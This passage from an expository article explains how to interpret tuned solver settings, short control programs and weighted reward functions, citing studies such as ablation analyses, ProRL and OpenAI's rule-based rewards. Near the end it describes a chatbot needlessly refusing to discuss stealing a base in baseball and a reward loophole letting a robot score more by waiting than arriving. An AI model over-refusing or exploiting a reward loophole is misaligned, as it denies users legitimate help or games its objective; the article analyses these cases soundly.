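| LPG, satellite | 66 | 35 | 17.9 | 7.58 | 5.78 | 85% |
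| LPG, zenotravel | 66 | 33 | 29.4 | 8.26 | 2.09 | 77% |

In every case, one to four changes accounted for more than 95% of the gain. Fawcett and Hoos conclude that many of the other changes are "spurious side effects" of the search. For example, six consecutive changes to CPLEX each moved the average by less than a hundredth of a second.

The percentages understate how useful the remaining changes are, because the penalty for unfinished problems dominates the averages. On the depots problems, for example, LPG with one change is still 2.3 times slower than the fully tuned version. The penalty also hides which problems improved. SPEAR's median time was 0.50 seconds before tuning and 0.53 after, so tuning helped with the hard problems but didn't speed up a typical one.

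Two of LPG's settings behave like repair and restarts in the example. One chooses how the planner explores nearby plans, and the other has an effect only for certain values of the first. On the depots problems, changing the first moved the average time from 1.015 to 1.014 seconds, and then changing the second cut it to 0.658. On zenotravel, these two settings accounted for 88% of the gain when the analysis ran in one direction, while a different pair accounted for 86% when it ran in the other. A developer who saw the results from only one direction would have a convincing explanation but wouldn't know there was another.

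Fawcett and Hoos also compared the best and second-best results of the ten tuning runs. The two CPLEX configurations differed in 29 settings but scored 5.4 and 5.9 seconds, and every mixture on the path between them scored between 4.7 and 6.3. Few of those 29 values can be explained by the problems being solved. SPEAR's two best configurations differed in 19 settings, and one mixture on the path between them averaged 94 seconds, although both configurations scored below 2.3. Copying half the values from one good SPEAR configuration into another could therefore produce a bad one.

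### Importance as a share of variance

An ablation needs new runs of the solver. Hutter and colleagues instead use the records that a search has already made. Their method, *functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance), starts with a random forest that predicts the score of any configuration. For each value of one setting, it averages the predictions over all values of all the other settings. If these averages differ a lot from one value to another, the setting is important. The method then does the same for pairs and subtracts what the two settings explain separately, which leaves their interaction. Written out, the predicted score splits into

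```
score = overall mean + one term per setting + one term per pair + ...
```

The variances of the terms add up to the total variance, and a setting's importance is its term's share of that total.

Suppose that each setting in the scheduling program is either at its default or its tuned value, and that the effects add up as in the table, except that tuning both repair and restarts saves an extra 20 seconds. The job order then accounts for 92.3% of the variance in running time, repair for 3.1%, restarts for 2.1%, and the interaction between repair and restarts for 2.6%. The job order's share of the variance is larger than its 75% share of the time saved because variance is calculated from squared effects, which gives large effects more weight.

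Hutter and colleagues found that the individual effects of settings together explained between 20% and 88% of the variance in performance for the solvers they tested. Interactions between pairs of settings explained up to 45%. For Auto-WEKA, the choice of learning method was the most important setting on each of five representative datasets, explaining 31% to 58% of the variance.

A setting that explains much of the variance in performance may still offer little gain from tuning. On one set of CPLEX problems, single settings explained 55% of the variance, mostly because some values were terrible and the defaults were best. When Hutter and colleagues counted every configuration worse than the default as equal to it, the share fell to 5%. Fawcett and Hoos point out that tuning had not changed six of the ten settings that functional ANOVA ranked highest on the wildlife problems. A reader needs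 the variance analysis to learn which settings could break the program, and an ablation to learn what tuning achieved.

### Curves and formulas

Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, object that an importance score does not show how a setting acts. A partial dependence plot shows this by drawing the average predicted score against the value of one setting, using the same averages as functional ANOVA. In an example from Hutter and colleagues, a program that finds topics in documents processes them in batches, and batch size accounts for 65% of the variance in its quality. The curve shows that larger batches are consistently better. A second curve shows that running time is lowest at intermediate sizes, so about 1,000 documents per batch is a good compromise, which comes close to explaining why someone would choose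 that value.

The curves are less reliable when the records come from an efficient search. Bayesian search spends most of its trials where scores are good, so its model has little data elsewhere and predicts poorly there. The average gives these poor predictions the same weight as the good ones. Moosbauer and colleagues add uncertainty bands to the curve and split the space of settings into regions, so that readers can look at the regions the search explored well.

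Another option is a formula that gives performance from the settings. Segel, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Explanations for Hyperparameter Optimization*, find one with symbolic regression, a search over mathematical expressions. They found that the tuning search's uneven sampling distorts formulas fitted directly to its records, and that fitting them to the tuning search's own predictive model works better. A penalty on length lets the user trade accuracy for a shorter formula. The formula describes how the score changes with a setting, but the reader still has to work out why. *DeepCAVE* (Segel, Graf and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for visualizing and analysing AutoML runs.

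### Dividing the credit for interactions

In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) address the problem that repair and restarts posed for ablation. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It averages what each change adds over every order in which the changes could be made, which splits every interaction equally among the settings involved. In the scheduling program, repair and restarts each get half of the 20 seconds that their interaction saves. Repair also saves one second alone, so it is credited with 11 seconds, and restarts lose one second alone, so they are credited with 9.

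| Setting | Credit from ablation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 60 s | 60 s |
| Repair | 1 s | 11 s |
| Restarts | 19 s | 9 s |
| Cache | 0 s | 0 s |

The Shapley values are fairer, but 11 and 9 could also describe two settings that work independently. Wever and colleagues therefore report interactions separately, using positive numbers for settings that reinforce each other and negative numbers for settings that are redundant.

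An ablation of a language model's training settings attributed most of the improvement over the default to the initial learning rate. A second analysis calculated the best score reachable by tuning each subset of settings and leaving the rest at their defaults. By this measure, the learning rate and the momentum, another training constant, were equally important, with a negative interaction. The ablation had correctly identified what made this configuration better than the default, but the search could have reached a similar score by tuning the momentum instead, and a reader could not learn this from the winning values.

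The number of combinations grows quickly, but most seem to matter little. Interactions among up to three settings almost completely described the benchmarks that Wever and colleagues examined. They also found that SMAC's predictive model, during a search of about 6,000 trials, captured the most important settings early but needed many more trials to capture the interactions correctly. The records of a short search are therefore a better guide to single settings than to combinations. The result also depends heavily on the default chosen for comparison.

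### A formula written by people and tuned by SMAC3

When a program has only a few settings, a reader can check the explanation against the formula itself. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program has to find a hidden string of n zeros and ones, and the only feedback is f, the number of correct positions. It keeps the best string so far. In each round it makes several mutants of that string, picks the best of them, mixes it with the original to make several crossovers, and keeps the best crossover if it is at least as good as the original. The fewer strings the program has to score, the better.

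The program can change the number of mutants, the number of crossovers and the mutation rate as it goes along. Nguyen and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them, plotted its choices, and wrote rules by hand that followed the main trends. (Some of the control programs in the next section come from automatic imitation of a network instead.) With r for √(n/(n − f)), which grows as fewer errors remain, their rules were:

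```
mutants       = 1      if f/n <= 0.95  else r
mutation_rate = 0.001  if f/n <= 0.95  else 1
crossovers    = 2 * r
```

They then replaced the constants with four adjustable ones and let SMAC3, the current version of SMAC, tune them on strings of 200 to 2,000 positions. The budget was a million runs of the program. The result was:

```
mutants       = 1        if f/n <= 0.9596  else r
mutation_rate = 0.00104  if f/n <= 0.9590  else 1
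crossovers    = 4.8923 * r
```

Tuning improved performance by 6.8%. The cost per position is about 6.9 under an older rule derived from theory, 5.0 under the hand-written rules and 4.7 after tuning. These figures stay nearly constant up to 40,000 positions, far beyond the tuning range.

A reader can work out a lot from the tuned version. With a mutation rate near 0.001, almost every mutant differs from the original in exactly one position, and only about one in 2,000 differs in more. Mixing two strings that differ in one position can only reproduce one of them, and the program doesn't score strings it already has. So until 95.9% of the positions are correct, the program just flips one position at a time, and the multiplier 4.8923 has practically no effect. At the switch, a random flip corrects an error about once in 24 tries, so it makes sense for another method to take over around there.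 The same reasoning explains why SMAC3 left 0.001 almost unchanged, because any very small number has the same effect.

The original value of 2 had some support, since the network's crossover numbers were roughly double those in the theoretical rule. Nguyen and colleagues also report that an earlier automatic tuning had suggested doubling, although the multiplier they list for it is 1.24. There is no comparable reason in the formula for 4.8923. SMAC3 searched only between 1 and 5, and this value is close to the top of that range. The best value may be higher, in which case the limit people set explains the result better than any feature of the problem.

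Functional ANOVA attributed 30.8% of the variance to the point where the mutation rate switches and 30.3% to the crossover multiplier. Tuning moved the switch point only from 0.95 to 0.959, so its high share mostly reflects how bad other values between 0.5 and 1 would have been. An ablation from the old constants to the new ones would show how the 6.8% divides among them, and would take ten full evaluations, about 1% of the search's budget.

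The three rules also interact. In an ablation of the hand-written version with 3,000 positions, the search effort per position was 6.72 with the theoretical rule and 5.89 with the new crossover rule alone. Adding the new rule for mutants raised it to 6.01, but also adding the new mutation rate lowered it to 4.83. A developer who tested the mutant rule before adding the new mutation rate would have discarded the rule.

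Nguyen and colleagues call the tuned policy transparent and interpretable because of its equations. From these, a researcher can see when the program changes its behaviour and can try to prove how long it will take. A proof can leave the multiplier as a symbol, so nobody has to justify the value 4.8923. They also conclude from the tuning that the hand-written rule for mutants was already close to the best, and that the number of crossovers should be separate from the number of mutants and much larger. People can apply both lessons without remembering the constants, though neither explains why more crossovers help.

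### Which setting mattered and why it helped

Hutter and colleagues describe a case in which a developer worked out why a tuned setting helped. SPEAR has 20 rules for choosing the next variable to examine, and the choice of rule accounted for nearly all of its improvement on software checking. The best rule took variables in the order they were created, and one of the worst took them in reverse. SPEAR's developer had not known which of the two would work better, but after seeing the result he realised that translating these software problems into logic creates the important variables first.

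The analysis had identified the setting, but the explanation depended on his knowledge of the translation, which was in neither the solver nor the search's records. It is also useful in practice, because it implies that the setting could fail if someone rewrote the translation to create variables in a different order. On another family of verification problems, several standard rules that favour recently active variables did well instead.

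A setting's importance depends on the training problems in the same way. *Hyperparameter Importance for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree's maximum depth, which should matter when the inputs affect the outcome in combination and hardly at all when their effects add up. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) applies functional ANOVA to many datasets to find the settings that usually matter for three common learning methods. Its results are a good guide to what to tune first on a new dataset, but the usual pattern may not hold there.

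A developer could reply that knowing how important each setting is is enough for debugging, since someone facing 21 changed settings needs only a short list of where to look, not a theory of each one. *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021) warns that sophisticated components may be credited with gains that minor changes produced, and an ablation can correct this without any theory. Moosbauer and colleagues suggest comparing the curves with what an expert expects, since a mismatch may point to a bug. Wever and colleagues tested a similar use by building a faulty optimizer that never tuned the most important setting, and their analysis singled out that setting.

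The reply holds as long as the problems stay the same. Fawcett and Hoos also ran their LPG configurations on problems the configurations were not tuned for. On the depots problems, the default averaged 38 seconds and the version tuned for satellite problems averaged 2,644. With only the first two of the satellite changes, the average was 6.2 seconds, so leaving out the less important changes can make a configuration more widely useful. Adding the third change, to a setting called `noise`, raised the depots average from 6.2 to 225 seconds. That change had improved the satellite average by just 2%, and a developer could easily have kept it as harmless.

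The most important setting was no safer to reuse on other kinds of problems. It gave LPG most of its gain on both depots and satellite problems, but on zenotravel the value tuned for depots raised the average time from 29 seconds to 1,115. A developer who knew only that the setting was important would have had to run the zenotravel problems to find this out, though one who knew why it helped on the first two might have foreseen it.

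## Short control programs with fitted constants

A program that drives a simulated car can fit on a few lines. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, have proposed such programs as a readable alternative to neural networks. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method for producing them. The method is now dated, but later work still builds on it, and its programs are short enough to print in full.

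### Imitating a neural network

The task was to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. At each step, a program receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the accelerator and steering. Verma and colleagues supplied a template that allows if-conditions and PID controllers, a standard engineering device. A PID controller calculates the error between a reading and a target, then adds up three weighted terms. The *proportional* term responds to the present error. The *integral* term adds up past errors, so a small, persistent error still gets corrected. The *derivative* term responds to how fast the reading is changing, which helps prevent overshooting.

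The method first trains a neural network to drive and records its sensor readings and actions over one lap. It then lists short programs that fit the template, and a Bayesian search sets their constants so that each program imitates the network as closely as possible. The program that gets the highest reward becomes the starting point and drives a lap. It gets into situations the network never encountered, so the method records what the network would have done there, adds these examples to its data, and searches among similar programs. The method stops when the reward no longer improves.

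The search needed both the network and the template. Without the network, it produced a program that took twice as long per lap on the easier of two tracks, and within the twelve-hour limit it found none that could finish the harder one. Without the template, it found no program that could complete a lap of either track.

This is the accelerator program for Aalborg, the harder track, in a plainer layout:

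```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

accelerator = 3.97  * (target - rpm)
            + 0.01  * (sum of (target - rpm) over the last 5 readings)
            + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The track position runs from −1 to 1, with 0 on the centre line, and `rpm` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The five questions

A reader can easily trace how the program reaches its output. Suppose the car is on the centre line and the engine speed rises to 0.41 after four readings of 0.40. The proportional term gives 0.119, the integral term 0.002 and the derivative term −0.488. The total is negative, so the program releases the accelerator even though the engine is still below its target speed.

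The names of the terms are less reliable. In a textbook controller the integral term keeps growing for as long as an error lasts, but here it covers only five readings. At a steady engine speed it equals five times the present error, so it does the same job as the proportional term, just as the two link counts in the message filter do the same job as each other. The integral term's importance also varies widely between programs. The table compares the Aalborg program with one from the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, and with one from a successor method introduced in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019).

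| Constant | Aalborg, 2018 | CG-Speedway-1, 2018 | Successor method, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre band | ±0.001 | ±0.0001 | ±0.011 |
| Target inside / outside the band | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| Proportional weight | 3.97 | 0.95 | 3.54 |
| Integral weight | 0.01 | 5.02 | 0.03 |
| Derivative weight | 48.79 | 43.89 | 53.39 |

For a steady error, the integral term supplies about 1% of the response in the Aalborg program and 96% in the Speedway program. A reader who learned what the integral term does from one program would badly misjudge its role in the other.

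The table also gives a rough answer to the test of reason. The three derivative weights differ by little more than a fifth, which suggests that the task partly determines this constant. The integral weights, however, differ by a factor of 500. This comparison is less clean than the repeated tuning suggested for Stockfish, because the tracks and methods differ too. The only available reason for the exact value 48.79 is that it made the program act like the network, which nobody can read.

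The band is only a thousandth of the range of track positions, and its width varies 110-fold between the three programs, although the two targets look like a sensible rule to go faster when the car is well placed. On Speedway, a separate search without if-conditions found a program only 0.04 seconds a lap slower, so the rule is practically useless there. On Aalborg, the rule saved about 6 seconds out of 165. These comparisons are fairer than simply deleting the rule, because the separate search refitted the other constants.

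A threshold can also have a range of equally good values. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) presents an algorithm that searches for small decision trees that control a system, and gives an example with the candidate thresholds 1, 2 and 3. If the system never enters a state between 1 and 2 during a run, those two thresholds produce the same run, so the algorithm skips the second. A threshold of 1 may therefore mean only "somewhere between 1 and 2".

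The program's behaviour is easier to predict because it reads only two of the 29 sensors. It can't slow down for a bend, for example, until the bend has changed the car's position or engine speed. In 2018, Verma and colleagues designed a hard test by blocking the two sensors they could see the program relied on. With each reading missing half the time, the program still drove 1,477 metres on the Aalborg track before crashing, while the network drove 71.

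Whether an edit is safe depends on the constants. Deleting the integral term would hardly change the Aalborg program but would remove nearly all of the Speedway program's response to a steady error. Some evidence suggests that people can edit programs of this general kind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a study in which users analysed a program written by LEAPS and changed it to earn more reward. LEAPS is a 2021 system that writes programs for simple grid worlds. Its programs consist mostly of named actions and yes-or-no conditions, and their only numbers are small repeat counts, so the study provides little evidence about editing a weight such as 48.79.

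### Slower than the network, but safer on new tracks

The 2018 programs were slower than the network on the training tracks, but they also finished laps on four tracks that neither had been trained on.

| Track | Neural network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 |
| CG Track 2 (new) | crashed | 1:41 |
| E-Road (new) | crashed | 1:52 |
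| Alpine 2 (new) | crashed | 3:17 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | crashed | 3:20 |

The 2019 results were less favourable. Over 25 repeated runs on each of five tracks, programs from the 2018 method crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated, from 24% of runs on the easiest track to 92% on the hardest. Programs from the successor method crashed in 4% to 16% of runs. They also finished a lap in at least half the runs for 10 of the 20 possible pairings of a training track with a different test track, while the networks did so for 2.

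In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs generalized because they drove more slowly, not because of their simple form. They trained new networks with a reward that gave less weight to speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track, but about three quarters of those also finished CG Track 2 and 69% finished E-Road. Only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, and all 4 finished both of its test tracks.

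A cautious network can therefore transfer to new tracks too. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would stop transferring if a search optimised them better for the training tracks. If they are right, a program's ability to handle a new track depends partly on constants such as the target of 0.40, and more tuning could remove that ability without changing the program's structure.

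### Fitting the constants with a solver

In 2018, Verma and colleagues also tried setting the constants with a logic solver. For each recorded situation, they wrote a constraint requiring the program's action to match the network's within a fixed error, then had the solver satisfy as many constraints as possible. They compared this method with Bayesian search on three classic control games.

| Game | Neural network | Solver | Bayesian search | Counts as solved |
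|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −63 | −84 | −127 | no threshold |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 198 | 183 | 143 | 195 |
| MountainCar (rock a weak car up a hill) | −85 | −108 | −144 | −110 |

The solver did better in all three games because they allow only two or three actions, which suits exact constraints and gives Bayesian search little information. The solver did not scale to the continuous actions needed for driving, so Bayesian search set all the driving constants.

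After a solver run, an engineer can list which recorded situations the chosen constants match and which they don't, and this partly explains the values. Bayesian search returns constants with a low total error, but the engineer has to work out separately where the errors occur.

### Rebuilding a program from its explanation

The 2018 paper does not measure legibility and says that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) observed in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that papers in this area usually just printed a program and declared it interpretable. They proposed an automatic test of interpretability.

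A language model receives a program and explains it in ordinary words. A second model receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. The score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original. A third model rejects explanations that contain programming jargon, and the instructions forbid going through the code line by line. The second model makes five attempts per explanation, and the best one counts. GPT-4 filled all three roles.

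Bashir and colleagues first tried ten C programs for standard problems such as sorting and finding prime numbers. The ordinary versions all scored 1, and versions that had won a contest for unreadable code all scored 0. This is a very easy contrast, and a model given only the description "this sorts a list" can write a sorting program.

The second, harder experiment used strategies for MicroRTS, a small war game. Lines that had no effect were added to make the strategies less readable. The table gives the share of game situations in which the original and rebuilt programs chose the same actions.

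| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores fall as clutter increases, as expected. In the first group, a different strategy picked at random agreed with the original 73% of the time, so the explanations of that group's most cluttered programs were no better than a random guess. Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with people as the gold standard. They note that the model may draw on more knowledge of a game than the intended readers have, and that it may fail on a clear program in an unfamiliar language.

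They did not apply the test to driving programs, so we can only infer what it would show about tuned constants. An explanation of the Aalborg program might read, "Aim for a moderate engine speed, a little higher on the centre line, and ease off sharply when the engine speeds up." That would help a person, but a model rebuilding the program would have to guess the weights, and could easily choose 5 where the original has 48.79. The program would then score badly even though the explanation was good. If the explanation instead stated every weight in words, the rebuilt program would behave perfectly, but readers still would not know why any weight has its value.

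Bashir and colleagues warn that a model could pass on a whole neural network by describing its layout and copying its weights, so they forbid line-by-line accounts. But their instructions explicitly allow numbers. The explanation they print for one MicroRTS strategy repeats its limits of 8 heavy units, 100 light units and 25 resources, and the rebuilt program contains all three. A player can understand these counts, but the instructions would also allow the weights of a PID controller, which have no such meaning.

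One could run the test twice, once with numbers allowed in the explanation and once without. A small difference between the scores would mean that words alone can convey most of the program's behaviour, and a large one would mean that most of it depends on the constants. A high score would still show only that the explanation describes what the program does, because the test doesn't check whether it explains why a constant has its value.

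### ProRL and its white-box conditions

The claim that such programs are readable is still current. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present ProRL, which writes programs for job shop scheduling, the problem of ordering jobs on machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. A program doesn't place jobs directly. It chooses among five rules that factories already use, such as taking the shortest task first. A local search finds the arrangement of if-conditions and a Bayesian search sets the constants, without a network to imitate. (SMAC3 had a narrower job with the evolutionary algorithm's policy, since people had already written the formulas.)

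Here is a ProRL program with the names spelled out:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*machine_imbalance - 0.84*free_machines
        + 1.20*available_tasks - 0.84*job_imbalance
        - 1.84*task_imbalance > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*machine_imbalance + 1.66*free_machines
        + 1.35*available_tasks - 1.98*job_imbalance
        + 1.46*task_imbalance > 0:
    take the job with the fewest tasks remaining
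else:
    take the shortest task
```

On the largest standard problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were on average 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for a neural network that chose among the same five rules. But the search ran separately on each problem, so each set of constants was fitted to one list of jobs and one set of machines.

Hu and colleagues call the linear conditions "white-box and interpretable" and limit programs to a depth of 4 because people find large programs hard to understand. A full tree of that depth has 15 conditions with six constants each, or 90 tuned numbers. A separate limit on program length may rule out the largest trees.

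Their main evidence of interpretability is ChatGPT-4.1's explanation of this one program, which goes through the signs and sizes of the weights. They suggest checking that each influence claimed in such an explanation matches the sign of its weight. An explanation can pass that check and still mislead. In the second condition, `available_tasks` has a weight of +1.35, so it seems to favour the job with the fewest tasks remaining. Suppose `task_imbalance` is 0.8 and the other four inputs are 0.5. The first condition comes to −0.317 and the second to 0.453, so the program chooses the job with the fewest tasks remaining. If `available_tasks` then rises to 0.8, the first condition becomes 0.043, and the program switches to the job with the most work remaining. The increase has the opposite effect to the one the weight's sign suggests, because the program no longer reaches the second condition.

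Hu and colleagues ran no tests with human readers and describe such studies as a valuable future step. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents another method for learning readable programs, also leaves evaluation with people to future work. "White-box" therefore means that a person can trace the program by working through its arithmetic. Whether factory operators can predict what the program will do or edit it safely remains untested.

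### Proofs about short programs

A defender of these programs can answer that nobody needs to know why a weight is 48.79 if a solver can prove that the program behaves acceptably for every possible input. The solver can check the finished program this way whatever constants the search returns.

In 2018, Verma and colleagues proved that the Aalborg steering program's output stays between −101.08 and 101.08 if the track position stays between −1 and 1. They admit that this limit is of little use in TORCS, which cuts off extreme values anyway. They also proved a smoothness property. If the latest changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, two successive accelerator values differ by less than 0.49.

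A reader can confirm the second result by hand. The derivative term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or 0.293. Switching between the two targets changes the proportional term by 3.97 × 0.04, or 0.159, and the change in engine speed adds at most 0.024. The integral term adds about 0.002. The total is 0.478, just under the limit. Unlike the search's score, this calculation also shows which constants matter for smoothness.

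Neural networks were much harder to check than programs. Verma and colleagues used a network with three layers of 600 units and knew of no tool that could verify it in a reasonable time. In 2019, a solver proved a similar smoothness property for the successor method's program in about half a second.

The proof holds for only one set of constants. The Speedway program has the same structure and line names as the Aalborg program, but crossing the edge of the centre band at a steady engine speed changes its accelerator value by 1.04, more than twice the limit proved for Aalborg. An engineer therefore has to repeat the proof after every retuning, which is easy because it takes half a second.

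These proofs also concern the program, not the car. They relate sensor readings to outputs, and a car can leave the track with perfectly smooth acceleration. To prove that it stays on the track, someone has to supply a mathematical model of how the car responds, and the result is only as good as that model. Demirović and colleagues make the same point about decision trees, since existing methods for verifying them need an explicit model of the system. (The barrier guarantees in the section on safety filters need one too.)

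ProRL also describes its programs as easy to verify, but its "policy verification" is a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions in which the three chosen rules form separate clusters. The plot proves nothing about situations between the samples. The program's behavior in one such class of situations can be proved in a line. All five inputs lie between 0 and 1, so when `job_imbalance` and `task_imbalance` are both 0, the first condition is at least 1.00 − 0.84 = 0.16, and the program always takes the job with the most work remaining. A factory manager could decide whether that is acceptable without knowing where 0.84 came from.

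## Reward functions with written rules and fitted weights

The driving and scheduling programs choose actions themselves. A reward function only scores what another system has done, and training then changes that system so that it earns higher scores. Engineers often write the reward as a weighted sum of named terms:

```
reward = 1 * polite + 5 * answers_question - 10 * dangerous_advice
```

This reward function looks like a specification. The trained system is usually a neural network, so the reward function may be the only readable description of how it is supposed to behave. The terms list what matters, and a reader would like to interpret the weights as priorities, with safety well ahead of manners, but whether that is right depends on how someone chose the weights.

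### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used a sum of this kind to teach chatbots when and how to refuse. Newer systems use much longer lists of criteria, but this one is a clear example of combining written rules with fitted weights.

The team started from a written policy with three kinds of response. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, with a short apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. Someone who talks about self-harm gets a soft refusal, which also acknowledges their feelings. The chatbot should comply with safe requests. The team then wrote 21 true-or-false statements about an answer, called propositions. One is "Response contains a short apology", and another is that the response uses judgmental language.

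A language model, the grader, reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Written rules combine these probabilities into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". Depending on the kind of response, this produces between 18 and 23 numbers, and the total reward is:

```
total = helpfulness score + sum of (weight * probability)
```

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's comparisons of answers.

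The weights were fitted using answers written by a language model, four for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one harmful answer. The written rules rank the four answers. The weights are then adjusted to make the better answer's total in each pair at least 1 higher than the worse one's. A pair that falls short adds the shortfall to the loss, max(0, 1 + worse total − better total).

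Researchers on the team judged the trained chatbots' answers to 283 safe prompts and 70 that called for a refusal, without seeing which model had written which answer. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of the two percentages.

| Training | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
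| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The advantage over the helpfulness-only chatbot is small here, but it was much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. A separate moderation model flagged 26% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's answers, compared with 4% for the chatbot trained with the rule-based reward and 1% for the one trained with human labels. The chatbot trained with human labels was the most cautious, and refused, for example, to discuss how to steal a base in baseball.

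### What a fitted weight means

These weights are fitted using the gradient of the loss on ranked examples, not by black-box search, and no chatbot is trained to test a setting. This makes each weight easier to explain, but a weight still can't be read as the priority of its rule.

Suppose the reward model gives a good refusal 0.5, a judgmental refusal 0.9 and a harmful answer 1.4, the reverse of the order in the rules. With only three propositions, the smallest weights that put the answers in order, with gaps of 1, are:

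```
refuses    +1.45      good refusal         0.5 + 1.45        =  1.95
judgmental -1.40      judgmental refusal   0.9 + 1.45 - 1.40 =  0.95
disallowed -1.45      harmful answer       1.4 - 1.45        = -0.05
```

Of the −1.40 for judgmental language, 0.40 only cancels the higher score that the reward model gives it. If the reward model had given the judgmental refusal −0.5, the gap of 1 would already exist and the weight would be 0. A reader who saw that 0 would conclude that judgmental refusals were acceptable, although the rules hadn't changed. The weights measure how much the reward model's scores must be corrected, so they are a case of deliberate compensation. This is also why Mu and colleagues require the weights to be fitted with the same reward model that will be used in training.

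Only the difference between the weights for "refuses" and "disallowed" matters, which is 2.90, so the split between them is arbitrary, as it was for the two link counts in the message filter. The two weights are equal in size because the fit includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The reason for a weight is nevertheless easier to find than after a black-box search. With weight decay of 0.05, the value used here, and assuming that it acts as the usual penalty on squared weights, the mathematics of the fit gives roughly:

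```
weight = 20 * average over all pairs of
         (probability in better answer - probability in worse answer),
         counting 0 for pairs that are already at least 1 apart
```

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are still too close together, and judgmental language occurs in the worse answer in 60 of them and in the better answer in 10. The weight is then 20 × (10 − 60)/1,000, or −1.0. An engineer can read those 100 pairs. Repeating the fit on different samples takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough.

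How well a weight's name describes what it applies to depends on the grader. On 518 answers that researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader was right 94% of the time on average, but only 83% of the time when judging whether an answer fully complied. The weight on that proposition therefore applies to whatever the grader classifies as full compliance.

Mu and colleagues also tried weights simple enough to justify at a glance. They gave the ideal class 1, acceptable answers with flaws in style 1/3, two kinds of bad answer −1/3 and disallowed answers −1. A medium-sized chatbot trained this way reached an F1 of 93.1, against 94.1 with fitted weights, a difference within the statistical error. But only 2.9% of its hard refusals had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% with fitted weights. Multiplying all five simple weights by ten raised that share to 67.5%. This kept the priorities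 among the classes the same but made the weights larger relative to the helpfulness score. A reader therefore can't judge a weight's effect without knowing how large that score usually is.

### Weights chosen because they trained the best robot

AutoRL, a method for training robots, uses black-box search to choose the weights in a reward function whose terms people wrote. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) applies it to two tasks, driving to a goal and following a path marked by waypoints. An evolutionary search proposed weights, trained a simulated robot from scratch with them, and recorded how often the robot reached the goal or how many waypoints it reached. After 1,000 such trials, each about 12 hours long, the search kept the weights that produced the most successful robot. Another search then chose the sizes of the neural network's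 layers.

These are the weights it found, with penalties shown as negative:

| Term | Drive to a goal | Follow a path |
|---|---|---|
| Each time step | −0.446 | −0.035 |
| Each metre from the goal or next waypoint | −0.333 | −0.910 |
| Collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Turning speed | −0.153 | not used |
| Obstacles | +0.671 per metre of clearance | −4.769 if closer than 0.53 m |
| Reaching the goal | +16.081 | not used |

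These numbers make no sense as priorities. The robot takes five steps per second, so the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for a delay of about a twentieth of a second in the goal task and 195 seconds in the path task, which is nearly twice the length of a training episode. Nobody decided that collisions matter so much more on a path. The search's objective counted only arrivals or waypoints, and a robot that crashes may lose those anyway, so the explicit penalty can take very different values.

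The goal reward also seems to contain a loophole. A robot that waits 2 metres from its goal and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle gains 1.342 for clearance and loses 0.446 for time and 0.666 for distance, a net reward of 0.23 per step. Over a 500-step episode this adds up to 115 before discounting, while reaching the goal adds 16.081. If arrival ends the episode, waiting could therefore produce a higher total reward. The trained robots nevertheless reached the goal in 89% of attempts in unfamiliar buildings. The search had tested these weights only with its own learning algorithm, and a robot trained with a different one might learn to wait.

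The search raised its objective, the share of goals reached in training, from 0.54 with hand-chosen settings to 0.90. In new buildings, results improved from 86.5% to 89% on the goal task and from 88.3% to 98.7% on the path task. Part of the improvement may come from the search over network sizes. The weights train this robot well, but readers can't infer from them how much the designers cared about collisions.

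### People adjusting rewards by trial and error

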